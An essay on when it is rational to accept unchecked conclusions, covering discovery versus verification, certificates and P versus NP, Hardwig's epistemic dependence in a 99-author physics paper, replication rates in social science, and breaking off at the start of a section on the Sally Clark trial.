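# Discovery and verification: when it is rational to accept a conclusion you have not checked

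## Finding an answer and checking one

Discovery means producing a candidate answer, theory or proof, by whatever route. Verification means establishing whether a candidate is correct, whoever produced it. The two tasks can require vastly different amounts of effort and skill, and different people usually do them. A patient swallows a pill whose effect one group of researchers found and another tested, and a motorist crosses a bridge relying on calculations she has never seen. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether people who rely on others in this way have knowledge or are just lucky in whom they trust. Mathematicians now face this question in their own work, where someone has to decide what to do with papers AI laboratories released in 2026 that human readers can barely understand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

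Finding an answer can take much more work than checking it. Suppose someone wants to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. The simplest method is trial division, which means trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one divides 8,051 without remainder. The first 22 primes fail, but the 23rd, 83, works and gives a quotient of 97. A second person who hears the answer "83 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the person who told her did the divisions, guessed, or habitually lies, because the multiplication gives the same result.

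The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. For a 270-digit number, trial division may have to run through candidates of up to 135 digits, more than any computer could ever try. Multiplying two 135-digit factors by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do with a pencil. Better search methods exist, but they still take a lot of computation. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic helped factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, and Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes this to coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. RSA, a widely used encryption system, lets anyone know the product of two large primes while only the key holder knows the primes, so it depends on this gap, though nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow.

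### The context of discovery and the context of justification

Philosophers of science distinguished finding from checking long before computer scientists did. Bacon and Newton had described methods meant to produce a result and justify it at the same time. In the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view spread that a hypothesis is justified when its consequences agree with observation, however it originated. In 1840, William Whewell separated the "happy thought" that begins a theory, for which he believed nobody could give rules, from the theory's development and verification. He still counted verification as part of discovery, but most later writers did not.

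Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher then in exile, gave the distinction its English names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Readers have usually taken his "context of discovery" and "context of justification" as a division of labour: how Einstein came to relativity is a matter for biographers and psychologists, and whether the evidence supports relativity is a matter for philosophers. Reichenbach was blunt about the first half. In a passage of 1951, which Arabatzis (2006), in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, quotes, he denied that logical rules could ever yield a "discovery machine" to take over from the genius. (For factoring, trial division is such a machine. It is merely slow.)

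Reichenbach's original distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification differed from the familiar version. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, went back to the pages where the two phrases first occur and found four tasks. Psychologists describe how scientists actually think. Philosophers describe scientists' arguments in a tidied form, which Reichenbach called a rational reconstruction; they then criticise those arguments against a standard, which for him was induction; and they advise scientists on what follows from the choices they face. On Aufrecht's reading, the two contexts separate only the psychologist's description from the philosopher's reconstruction, and criticism and advice fall outside the distinction. A reconstruction may even contain logical errors. Placing a theory in Reichenbach's context of justification therefore means setting out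 the case for it in order, without yet judging whether the case is good. Similarly, a reader who has only been handed a cleanly written proof does not yet know whether it is correct.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who catalogued the many uses of the distinction, proposed a leaner version that he thought nobody had attacked. It treats the contexts as two perspectives on the same claim. A person can ask descriptively how someone came to accept the claim, or normatively whether it is justified. Aufrecht agrees that the lean version is useful and denies only that it is Reichenbach's, or a core that all versions share. The lean version is also the one that fits the factoring example, where "how did you get 83?" and "does 83 times 97 make 8,051?" are separate questions.

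Much supports Arabatzis's view that the contexts of discovery and justification cannot be separated. Only something true can be discovered, so crediting someone with a discovery already involves judging the claim. Investigators also test their ideas as they go and discard most of them. In trial division, for example, the same division both finds the factor 83 and confirms it. The person who searched also learns that the 22 smaller primes fail, which the answer alone does not show.

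These points count against dividing discovery and verification into separate stages or professions. They don't undermine Hoyningen-Huene's distinction between two questions, since a person can still ask either one without the other. The objection is stronger where no quick check is available. Someone who can't test a claim directly has to ask who did the work, with what instruments, and under what pressure to get a particular answer. They can ignore the claim's origin only if they have another way to judge its merit.

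### Certificates, and P versus NP

In computer science, a certificate is extra information that makes a claim quick to check, as the factor 83 does for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and no certificate can make the checker accept a false yes. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the certificate and the time of the check grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The class P consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve from scratch within a time limit of that kind. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that whatever is easy to check is also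 easy to find.

It was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. The closest related news concerns a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with a proof of its own. The refutation has been only partly confirmed. OpenAI's proof has passed a machine check, and other researchers have posted proofs of the same conclusion. But Eurasia Review reported no verdict from the independent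 examination that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising, and the three had said beforehand that nobody should treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

The refutation, if it stands, would not imply that P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every *c* but still outgrows every fixed power of *n*. The separation of VP from VNP that both companies announced in November would not settle P versus NP either. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes VP versus VNP as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP.

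### Where checking is as hard as finding

A certificate supports a claim that something exists, such as a factor, a route or a setting of the switches. A claim that nothing of a certain kind exists needs different evidence. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden, measured on the map that the problem prescribed. Anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. But the list of places was no evidence that no shorter trip existed, because that is a claim about every other route. By June, according to Eurasia Review, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They closed the gap on 20 May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, proving that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's.

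Universal claims in mathematics are lopsided in the same way. In 1769 Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four fifth powers (his conjecture covered higher powers too). No one found a counterexample until 1966, when Lander and Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A schoolchild can check that equation in an afternoon. If Euler had been right, no number of failed attempts to find a counterexample would have proved it.

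A proof is a certificate for a universal claim, and sometimes a short one exists. To show that 8,051 has no prime factor below 83, one can divide it by each of the 22 smaller primes, or take the factorisation 83 × 97 and confirm that both numbers are prime, which takes four small divisions each. A number breaks into primes in only one way, so 8,051 has no other prime factors. But a short certificate is not guaranteed to exist. Complexity theorists call the class of problems whose *no* answers have short certificates coNP. Most of them expect it to differ from NP, and if it does, some problems with easily checked yes answers have correct no answers that no short certificate can establish.

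Without a proof, people usually rely on a record of failed searches. The first reason that Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives for thinking that P differs from NP is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one, which the writer calls worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". The second is that a fast algorithm for one hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The third is the writer's opinion. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, defends this sort of reasoning, arguing that a science can suffer from too much scepticism. He agrees with his colleague Scott Aaronson that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. That seems fair up to a point, but researchers had similar grounds for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers took it as a premise. A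 failed search is stronger evidence when the searchers are more capable, and a new kind of searcher can overturn the conclusion in a week.

### Grades of checking

Between redoing the work and taking someone's word there are several things that a checker can do. In rough order of what they demand of her:

1. She can reproduce the result by doing the work again herself. For the Swedish route that would mean another 85 years of processor time. Even so, two runs of the same faulty program will agree with each other.
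2. She can follow each step of the argument as it stands. This spares her the invention, but she has to be competent in the subject and alert from the first page to the last.
3. She can check a certificate. It costs little and she need trust nobody, provided that the certificate is for the claim she cares about. A formal proof that passes a proof assistant (a program that checks every step) is of this type, and Anthropic's notes on its own VP–VNP proof, as Eurasia Review reports, warn that the check does not establish whether the formal statement captures the intended claim.
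4. She can sample. If 100 lines of a 10,000-line proof are wrong, a random sample of 300 will miss them all only about one time in twenty. If a single line is wrong, the same sample will miss it 97 times in a hundred, and a single wrong line can sink a proof. (Randomised methods exist that get round this by changing the form of the proof.)
5. She can assess the source, by its record, competence, motives and independence from other sources, without touching the content at all.

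Assessing the source is the weakest of these and by far the most common. It also becomes less reliable each time a claim is retold. In late November 2026 Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that several reliable sources had left him virtually certain that AI laboratories held unpublished results bearing on code-breaking. He was much less sure what the results were, since exact statements might have been garbled in retelling. Within days people were repeating that a laboratory had broken RSA. The paper that Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reported.

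### Believing, knowing, understanding, accepting

Someone who believes a claim takes it to be true, but they know it only if it is true and they have good enough grounds for it. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes jurors persuaded by a skilled speaker of something only an eyewitness could know. He says the jurors judge correctly but do not know. Philosophers still dispute whether he is right or whether a reliable person's word (testimony) can pass on knowledge.

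Even a complete check of a proof may not give the checker an understanding of it. Henri Poincaré observed in *The Value of Science* (1905) that a spectator who can tell that every move in a chess game is legal does not necessarily understand the game, and he thought the same of a reader who verifies a proof line by line. This difference now matters in practice. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Impagliazzo would have preferred his hypothesis to be refuted by a human who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians may need years to understand solutions that he already takes to be correct.

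Acceptance differs from all of these because a person decides on it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to think and do. A lawyer can accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial while privately doubting it. The Computational Complexity post on 3SUM opens with a similar policy, which is to assume throughout that the recent proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct. Aaronson's "working assumption" is broader and covers any proof that comes directly from the two companies, "barring information to the contrary". He bases it on their record of backing up their claims with machine-checked proofs, so he is judging the source. Lance Fortnow had not verified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis himself, but he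 still called it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

How much checking a conclusion needs depends on what the person accepting it means to do and how serious a mistake would be. In June 2003 nobody knew whether Helsgaun's route was the shortest. A dispatcher would have been foolish to wait for the answer, because the route was at most 69 units in 855,597 too long, less than a hundredth of one per cent. A mathematician with the same evidence who wanted to publish that the route was the shortest had to wait until May 2004. The dispatcher's decision was easy because someone had proved how wrong she could be, and people who accept an unchecked conclusion seldom have such a bound.

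### Thinking for oneself

All this reliance conflicts with an old ideal of intellectual autonomy, which says that a person should hold a view only for reasons she has examined herself. The first rule of Descartes's method, in the *Discourse* of 1637, was never to accept anything as true that he did not evidently know to be so. In his earlier *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, he wrote that someone who has memorized all the proofs of others but cannot solve problems himself has learned history and is not a mathematician. Kant, in his 1784 essay on enlightenment, described the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance as immaturity, and blamed it on laziness and cowardice more than on a lack of intelligence.

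Locke is the most useful of the three here, because he saw that the ideal might hold for knowledge but not for acceptance. He wrote in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us not one jot more knowing, even when they happen to be true. But later in the book he considers a man who has never followed the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and who assents to it because a mathematician of good credit says so. Locke does not fault the man, though he holds that the man has probability rather than knowledge. He then lists what makes testimony more or less probable, including the number, integrity and skill of the witnesses.

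Kant made a similar concession in the *Logic*, which his pupil Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture notes in 1800. Kant allows that people may believe mathematical truths on testimony, although they cannot know them that way, because errors in mathematics are not easy to make and are easy to discover. Both reasons are facts about mathematicians and about proofs short enough for them to read, rather than about the believer, and the second holds only while somebody is able to find the mistake.

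## A physics result that no single author could check

In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a short article with 99 authors, none of whom could have found every mistake in it. They worked at universities and laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, and had measured how readily high-energy light produces charmed particles, which contain a type of quark called charm and decay almost at once. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig made the article his main example of the condition named in his title, which is having good reason to believe something only because other people have the reasons that bear on it directly. William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the 99, explained to Hardwig how the team had made the measurement.

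### Who did the work

At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, physicists bounced laser light off a beam of electrons to make very energetic photons. They aimed these at a chamber of liquid hydrogen, where charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and detectors triggered the cameras whenever a collision looked interesting. The experimenters then searched the photographs for particles that had decayed within a centimetre of the collision, and threw out decays that could have come from better-known particles. They found 47 charm events, and the published measurement uses the 37 that passed all the tests.

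The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five regional groups to analyze the data. Together they examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events. The West Coast group's 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the analysis took 180 person-years and the whole experiment took 280, or seven 40-year careers.

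Even with seven careers' worth of time, a physicist would have had no reason to repeat the work alone. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so she would have finished long after the result had stopped mattering. She would also have needed skills that no one person has. All 99 authors were experimentalists, with different specialities, and none could have made the changes in theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed the equipment and kept it working.

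The people who knew the data best drafted the article, the other authors corrected it, and the team met to argue over the methods of analysis. Even so, according to Hardwig, many authors of such an article will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The article had many authors for its time, but it was not unique. Of 42 articles on particle physics that the journal published over three months in 1983, five had more than 40 authors and only five had a single author.

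### From A's reasons to B's

Hardwig reduces the situation to two people, A and B, and a claim, *p*. B may be a member of the public or another of the 99 authors.

1. A has good reasons to believe *p*, namely evidence from her own inquiry.
2. B lacks that evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*.
3. Therefore B has good reasons to believe *p*.

The argument depends on the step from 2 to 3. Hardwig makes this step as hard to defend as he can by supposing that B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot judge the quality of A's evidence and may not even understand it. His example is his own belief that relativity is correct, which he holds although he struggled with freshman calculus and cannot read the books that support it. He still thinks the step holds, because the alternative is absurd. In any complex society, people collectively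 know far more than one person can take in. If nobody could rationally believe anything without holding the evidence, individuals would become less rational as their society learned more.

That argument shows the consequences of rejecting the step, but not why the step works. Hardwig's explanation is that B has good reasons to think A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and that a person who has inquired at length is less likely to be wrong than one who has not. He adds the condition that the inquiry must be "both necessary for and efficacious with respect to" settling the question. Years of systematic study make someone more reliable about charmed particles, but whether they do so in every academic field is a factual question, and B needs some idea of the answer.

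### When refusing to defer is the less rational course

Hardwig agrees that a person who dislikes this dependence can study a few chosen subjects and judge for himself. If he tried to do this for every subject, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the ones he had accepted from experts. Checking up on the experts does not make him independent either. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist has good reasons to believe that the doctors have good reasons to believe that the cardiologist knows her business. He may have better grounds for trusting her, but he now relies on the other doctors too.

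Hardwig concludes that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to people he acknowledges as experts. He may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the relevant training can tell whether it is devastating. Hardwig allows exceptions when the layman has good grounds to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He observes that such personal objections matter more coming from a layman than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself and has less need to ask about motives.

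The argument is convincing against a patient who rejects his doctors' diagnosis and makes his own. It is weaker against someone who suspends judgement. Hardwig allows this when experts disagree, but he should allow it more widely. If research in a field often fails to settle its questions, a layman can doubt a result from that field without claiming to know better than the person who reported it. Hardwig also speaks of deferring to "the community of experts for whom the expert usually speaks". A new result in a single article may not yet have the support of such a community.

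### Whether anybody knows the result

Someone may have good reasons to believe something without knowing it. In the physics case the evidence is spread across many people, and Hardwig illustrates the pattern with five, none of whom has all the evidence for the conclusion, *p*. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E knows only that D knows *p*. In an experiment, A might have calibrated the beam and B measured the tracks, while D combined the numbers and E read the article.

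Saying that nobody knows *p* would mean that most of modern science does not count as knowledge, and Hardwig leaves that answer to any "courageous enough epistemologist". He offers two others. On the first, D and E do know *p*, because a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim. On the second, the group knows *p* but no member does, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it allows a knower that is not a person. In 1985 Hardwig thought that the second answer might be easier to accept, though he left the choice to the reader.

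He returned to the question in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), where he leaned towards the first answer and defended the principle that if A knows that B knows *p*, then A knows *p*. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that this principle hardly needs defending. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if A knows that B knows *p*, she can infer that *p* is true. The difficulty is in knowing that B knows *p*. Members of a large collaboration rarely know that every colleague did his part properly, and they mostly have no particular evidence either way. They trust one another, and the principle doesn't settle whether that trust is enough.

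Kappel's own answer treats trust as a disposition to believe certain sources without first reasoning about them. He thinks this disposition can yield knowledge if people trust selectively and stop trusting when warning signs appear. His answer relies on reliabilism, the general theory that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. It explains how a physicist can know a result without separate evidence that each of her 98 co-authors is reliable. It also makes her knowledge depend on how often colleagues like hers get things right, which she may be unable to tell from her own position.

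### Is a reason to trust A evidence for the claim?

Hardwig also held a stranger view, which his critics call the no-evidence thesis. It holds that B's good reasons to believe *p* are evidence only that A knows what she is talking about, not evidence for *p*. Hardwig argues that the case for *p* does not get stronger when B learns of A's evidence. He adds that a chain of people citing one another must end in someone who has looked at the facts, because no one can establish a truth by asking what others believe. And if a third expert has evidence against *p*, A's evidence counts against his, but B's confidence in A does not.

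Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p* is, for B, evidence for *p*. People ordinarily talk this way, and courts hear testimony as evidence. Almassi adds that the thesis fits badly with the rest of Hardwig's view, and Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, explains why. Experts take most of what they believe from other experts. If testimony is never evidence, then an expert who relies on a colleague's word has no evidence for what she says, even though B's reason for deferring to her was that she had evidence.

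Moretti also gives a probabilistic argument, in which evidence for a claim is anything that should raise one's confidence in it. An expert's assertion of *p* raises B's confidence that she has strong evidence for it, and learning that she has strong evidence would raise his confidence in *p*. It does not always follow that her assertion raises his confidence in *p*, but it does follow if hearing her assert *p* would not make *p* less likely once B knew whether she had strong evidence. This condition nearly always holds in science and mathematics.

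Suppose that before the expert speaks, B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has strong evidence for *p*. He thinks *p* is 95 per cent likely if she has it and 30 per cent likely if she doesn't, so his overall confidence in *p* is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 43 per cent. If her assertion raises the chance that she has strong evidence to 90 per cent, his confidence in *p* rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 89 per cent. Given that increase, it would be odd to deny that her assertion gave him evidence.

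Hardwig's thesis survives only as a warning against counting the same evidence more than once. Moretti suggests that Hardwig could restrict it to evidence for the community as a whole. Once a community has A's measurements, it gains no new evidence when B announces that he believes A. If 98 co-authors vouch for a number because the same colleague told them all, it would be a mistake to count them as more than one witness. So B can treat A's word as evidence, but its strength depends on how reliable A is and how many people checked the result themselves.

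### Trust that people earn and trust they start with

David Hume, in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that B's reasons for trusting A come from experience. People believe witnesses because they have found that witnesses' reports are usually true, and they should believe them less where the reports have been true less often. On this view, a person trusts a friend's word for the same sort of reason that she trusts a thermometer. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and induction.

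The main objection is that nobody has made the necessary observations. C. A. J. Coady notes in *Testimony* (1992) that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, let alone made the observations that show the stars are immensely distant. A person has checked only a tiny fraction of what she has been told. If Hume meant the experience of mankind instead, she knows about that mostly because people have told her, so the justification is circular. Some reductionists answer that she doesn't need to justify trusting testimony in general, only to have grounds for trusting the particular speaker. This demands less, but small children could not meet even this requirement, and they learn a good deal from what adults say.

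Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, wrote in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that nature has given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them, which experience later restrains. Coady and other non-reductionists likewise treat testimony as a basic source of justified belief, like perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the idea as a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless she has a special reason to object. Critics chiefly complain that the rule licenses gullibility, because it doesn't require hearers to look for reasons to object, and speakers, unlike eyes and ears, can choose to deceive.

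The dispute matters less for readers of scientific articles than it first seems. The default rule is most plausible for things like the time, the weather or the way to the station, which speakers easily know and have little motive to lie about. A surprising experimental result is hard to know, and its authors' careers may depend on it. A reductionist wants to see the record of such results before trusting one. A non-reductionist can start from trust, but under her rule a poor record counts as a special reason for doubt.

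### Ninety-nine contributions, each 99 per cent reliable

Large collaborations seem to need implausibly reliable authors. Suppose that 99 authors each make one contribution, that each contribution has a 99 per cent chance of being free of error, and that errors occur independently. The chance that all 99 contributions are free of error is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. The article is therefore more likely than not to contain an error, even though every author is very good.

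If a colleague checks each contribution and catches nine errors in ten, each contribution is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound, and the chance that all 99 are sound rises to 0.91. The checkers need not be better than the people they check, as long as they do not make the same mistakes. Many errors are also harmless. For example, one badly measured photograph among 300,000 will not noticeably change a result that already has a wide margin of uncertainty.

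The charm experiment had some checks of this kind. The co-authors revised the draft and argued about the analysis, and they could compare the five groups' counts. But with so few events, a comparison would catch only large mistakes. A group with a third of the pictures should find about 16 of the 47 events, and chance alone would commonly change that number by three either way. A group that overlooked a quarter of its events would report about 12, which could be mistaken for chance variation.

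Some faults would escape every check inside the team. All five groups worked on photographs from the same chamber and beam, so if someone had misjudged the beam's intensity, the groups could have agreed and all been wrong by the same factor. Finding such a fault takes a second experiment with different apparatus. The rival technique that Bugg expected within three years would have made his team's article obsolete, but it would also have been the best test of whether the article was right.

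### Fraud among people who trust each other

The calculation assumes that any mistakes are honest. Someone who invents data can make them agree with everything his colleagues expect, so agreement is then no evidence that the data are real. Hardwig wrote in 1985 that scientists are horrified to find a cheat among them partly because they have to admit how much of their own work rests on results they have never checked. He says scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it".

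In his 1991 paper, as Kappel recounts it, Hardwig calls a scientist trustworthy if she reports what she believes truthfully, competently and conscientiously. He thinks a colleague from another speciality can't usually establish that she does. He also thinks self-interest often fails to keep scientists honest, so it doesn't remove the need to judge their characters. Colleagues detect cheating too rarely, and the same people don't deal with each other often enough for a bad reputation to deter them. He concludes that scientists have "no alternative to trust", and that they must trust one another's honesty as well as skill.

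Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies this. He holds that trusting a colleague's report means acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for it, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitter in this sense, though even Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in history, got a hit in only 36.6 per cent of his at bats. A lost hiker relies on a stranger who admits to being unsure of the way, and then asks the next person she meets. Machery argues that scientists can work together by relying on one another in this way, provided that they choose whom to rely on by real signs of competence and good intentions.

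He applies this to a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her group had been inventing his data. She had stopped looking at his original data after the first exciting results because, she later wrote, she "wanted to believe" them. Machery advises her to go on relying on colleagues without trusting them. But reliance as he defines it would not have protected her, since it also assumes that the other person is trying to report honestly, and the postdoc was not. The hiker's habit of asking again would have helped more, because a scientist who regards a report as only possibly right has a reason to keep checking the original data. Hardwig is correct that nobody can check every colleague's data, but a group leader can check some colleagues' data without announcing whose.

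### How often published findings hold up

Researchers can answer Hume's question about witnesses for published findings by repeating many studies and counting how many replicate. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the Open Science Collaboration's attempt to do this for 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Its 270 authors took articles from 2008 and by default repeated the last experiment in each. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review the plan, and recruited enough participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. A second analyst from outside the replication team redid every analysis.

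Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty when there is no real effect. The average effect size halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The replicating teams judged that 39 per cent of the effects had replicated, and 47 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's margin of error.

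In the project, the strength of the original evidence predicted which findings would replicate better than the original team's experience and expertise did. This suggests that ranking experts, which Hardwig recommends to laymen who want to do better, may be less useful than he supposed. It does not refute his argument, which compares experts with laymen and not with one another.

SCORE, a much larger programme funded by the research arm of the US Defense Department, published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 articles published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. When each article was counted once, 49 per cent replicated, meaning that the new test gave a significant result with the same pattern. Another 40 per cent showed no significant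 effect, and 10 per cent showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which is a drop from about 6 per cent of the variation between people explained to about 1 per cent.

The figure of one half is less certain than it looks. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. They chose their articles at random but could replicate only those for which they found a willing team and the necessary resources. They also tested only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat. And a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because the two studies always differ in some way. If a study from 2009 showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a team repeating it years later has to decide whether to show Obama again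 or the current president.

Other parts of SCORE looked at checks that need no new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 articles. When researchers reran the original analysis for 143 articles, they reproduced the published result exactly for 54 per cent and at least approximately for 74 per cent. Among articles with shared data and code, the second figure was 91 per cent. For another 100 articles, at least five analysts each analysed the same data in the way they thought best. Three-quarters of these analyses reached the original conclusion, and nearly all the others found no effect or were inconclusive.

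| Project | What the researchers repeated | Significant, same pattern | Typical correlation, original → replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies from 2008 | 36% | 0.40 → 0.20 (mean) |
| Tyner and colleagues, 2026 | Claims from 164 social-science articles, 2009–2018 | 49% | 0.25 → 0.10 (median) |

So if a reader accepts a positive finding from these journals, knowing nothing else about it, the chance that a careful repetition would bear it out is roughly even. Hardwig noted that most footnotes in a scientific article are appeals to authority, and that authors often use them to establish premises. If an argument has three findings from these journals as premises, each with an independent 49 per cent chance of replicating, the chance that all three will replicate is about one in eight. These replication rates show that Hardwig's condition, that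 inquiry in a field must actually settle its questions, can fail in fields with trained experts, peer review and respected journals, though they don't measure the reliability of particle physics, which has its own methods and record.

### Whether laypeople can tell which findings will hold up

According to Hardwig, a layman's own opinion of an expert's claim is worth very little. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested a similar claim in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They showed 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Other researchers had already tried to replicate all 27 and had succeeded with 14. One finding was that people who compare themselves with someone respected and popular report lower well-being. The participants said whether they thought each finding would replicate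 and how sure they were.

Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59 per cent of the time. A second group, who also saw a rating of how strong the original evidence was, reached 67 per cent. Since 14 of the 27 findings had replicated, a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 52 per cent, so an individual layperson's hunch adds little. The group as a whole did better when it was nearly unanimous. *Preprint*, a summary by the three researchers on Bayesian Spectacles, reports that participants largely agreed that ten of the findings would replicate, and all but the one about well-being did. They largely agreed that four would fail, and all four failed. They were divided on the remaining 13, of which five replicated.

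Fourteen findings are too few to support a rule, and these came from high-profile studies of everyday behaviour, with which ordinary people have some experience. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to be replicated successfully". Everyday experience would not help a layperson judge the charm measurement. Hardwig's claim that laymen should leave the judging to experts therefore fits physics better than it fits social psychology, where a widely shared feeling that a result is too odd to be true is some evidence against it.

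People who work at forecasting do better. SCORE ran two schemes. In one, small groups discussed each claim before estimating its chances of replicating. In the other, participants traded bets on the outcomes. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76 and 78 per cent respectively, using the best-performing measure for each scheme. None of the programme's three automated systems was consistently effective. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the leading entries in a separate contest for prediction models picked up some signal that the first round's entries had missed.

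However, results vary between sets of studies. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation for a simple opinion survey was 0.26, and they could not rule out zero. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one. But forecasts cost far less, and a research funder who can afford to repeat only one study in twenty could use them to choose which one.

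## A jury and an expert's number: the trial of Sally Clark

A juror who hears experts disagree cannot repeat their research or wait for someone else to do it. In November 1999 twelve jurors at Chester Crown Court had to decide whether Sally Clark, a solicitor, had murdered her two baby sons. They heard ten medical experts, five for the Crown and five for the defence, who disagreed widely about both deaths. They also heard a number, 1 in 73 million, from an eminent paediatrician. On 9 November they convicted her by ten votes to two. The number was wrong, and people with no knowledge of infant deaths could show why, but this error was not the Court of Appeal's main reason for freeing Clark in 2003.

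### The case against her

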